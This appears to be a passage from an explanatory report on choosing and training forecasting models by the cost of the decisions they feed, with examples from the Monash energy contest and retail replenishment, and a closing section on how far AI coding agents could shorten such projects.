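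Choosing among models by decision cost needs far fewer solves than training them on it. Testing 50 models on 12 months of Monash data would take 600 solves, or about six days at FRESNO's speed. Kazmi and Paskevich used this approach to choose a model's settings, such as the depth of its decision trees, while still training it on ordinary forecast error. *Optimising forecasting models for inventory planning* (Kourentzes, Trapero and Barrow, 2019) similarly chose a forecasting model's parameters by a combined measure of shortages and surplus stock.

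Kazmi and Paskevich tested the idea on a simulated building with a battery and an 11 kW limit on its grid demand. The model they chose by cost was less accurate than the one they chose by forecast error, but with it the building exceeded the limit much less and did almost as well as with a perfect forecast. When they relaxed the limit, more accurate models generally led to lower costs. They appear to have chosen the model using the same three months as the reported results, so the benefit may be smaller in other months.

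Retraining a general model on decision cost takes less time if the model already forecasts well. The Milan researchers started from a forecaster trained on squared error, and Zhou and colleagues suggest doing the same for stock ordering. At Monash, 5 passes instead of 100 would reduce the 2.8 years on one computer to about seven weeks. But the retrained model would be less useful to other departments, so the organisation should keep the original as well.

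Scenarios let several departments share one set of forecasts while each uses its own costs and constraints. Probabilistic forecasts can do the same for a retailer that serves many merchants. Zalando (2026) reports that its probabilistic replenishment system improved the financial results of about 70–80% of the merchants in its experiments. The rest did not gain, so a retailer still needs to check each merchant's results.

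Monash could sensibly start by giving more weight to Building 3 and choosing among existing models by decision cost. Neither step needs a new loss function for the timetable, and both would show how much money better forecasts could save before the university paid to train models on decision cost.

### What coding agents can reduce

AI coding agents can now do much of the programming for these systems, such as writing a stock simulator, connecting a forecaster to a solver and adapting the code to a new tariff. However, there doesn't seem to be a published comparison of what it costs to build a decision-focused forecaster with and without a coding agent.

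In the Monash contest, the planning period changed between October and November, and Stratigakos had to spend time modifying his optimiser, which made it harder to evaluate his method. An agent could make such a change quickly and write tests to catch mistakes like EVERGi's idle battery.

Suppose a project needs eight weeks of programming, six weeks to estimate the costs of forecast errors and seven weeks of solver time. If an agent cuts the programming to one week, the whole project gets only a third shorter, going from 21 weeks to 14.

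An agent could also reduce solver time by finding a better formulation, as Limmer and Einecke did when they split the timetable into stages. But once the formulation and solver are fixed, 100,000 solves take the same time whether an agent or a person wrote the code. Missing cost data is harder to deal with. An agent can search invoices and sales records, but if nobody recorded how many customers left after finding an empty shelf, the shop has to run an experiment or make an assumption.
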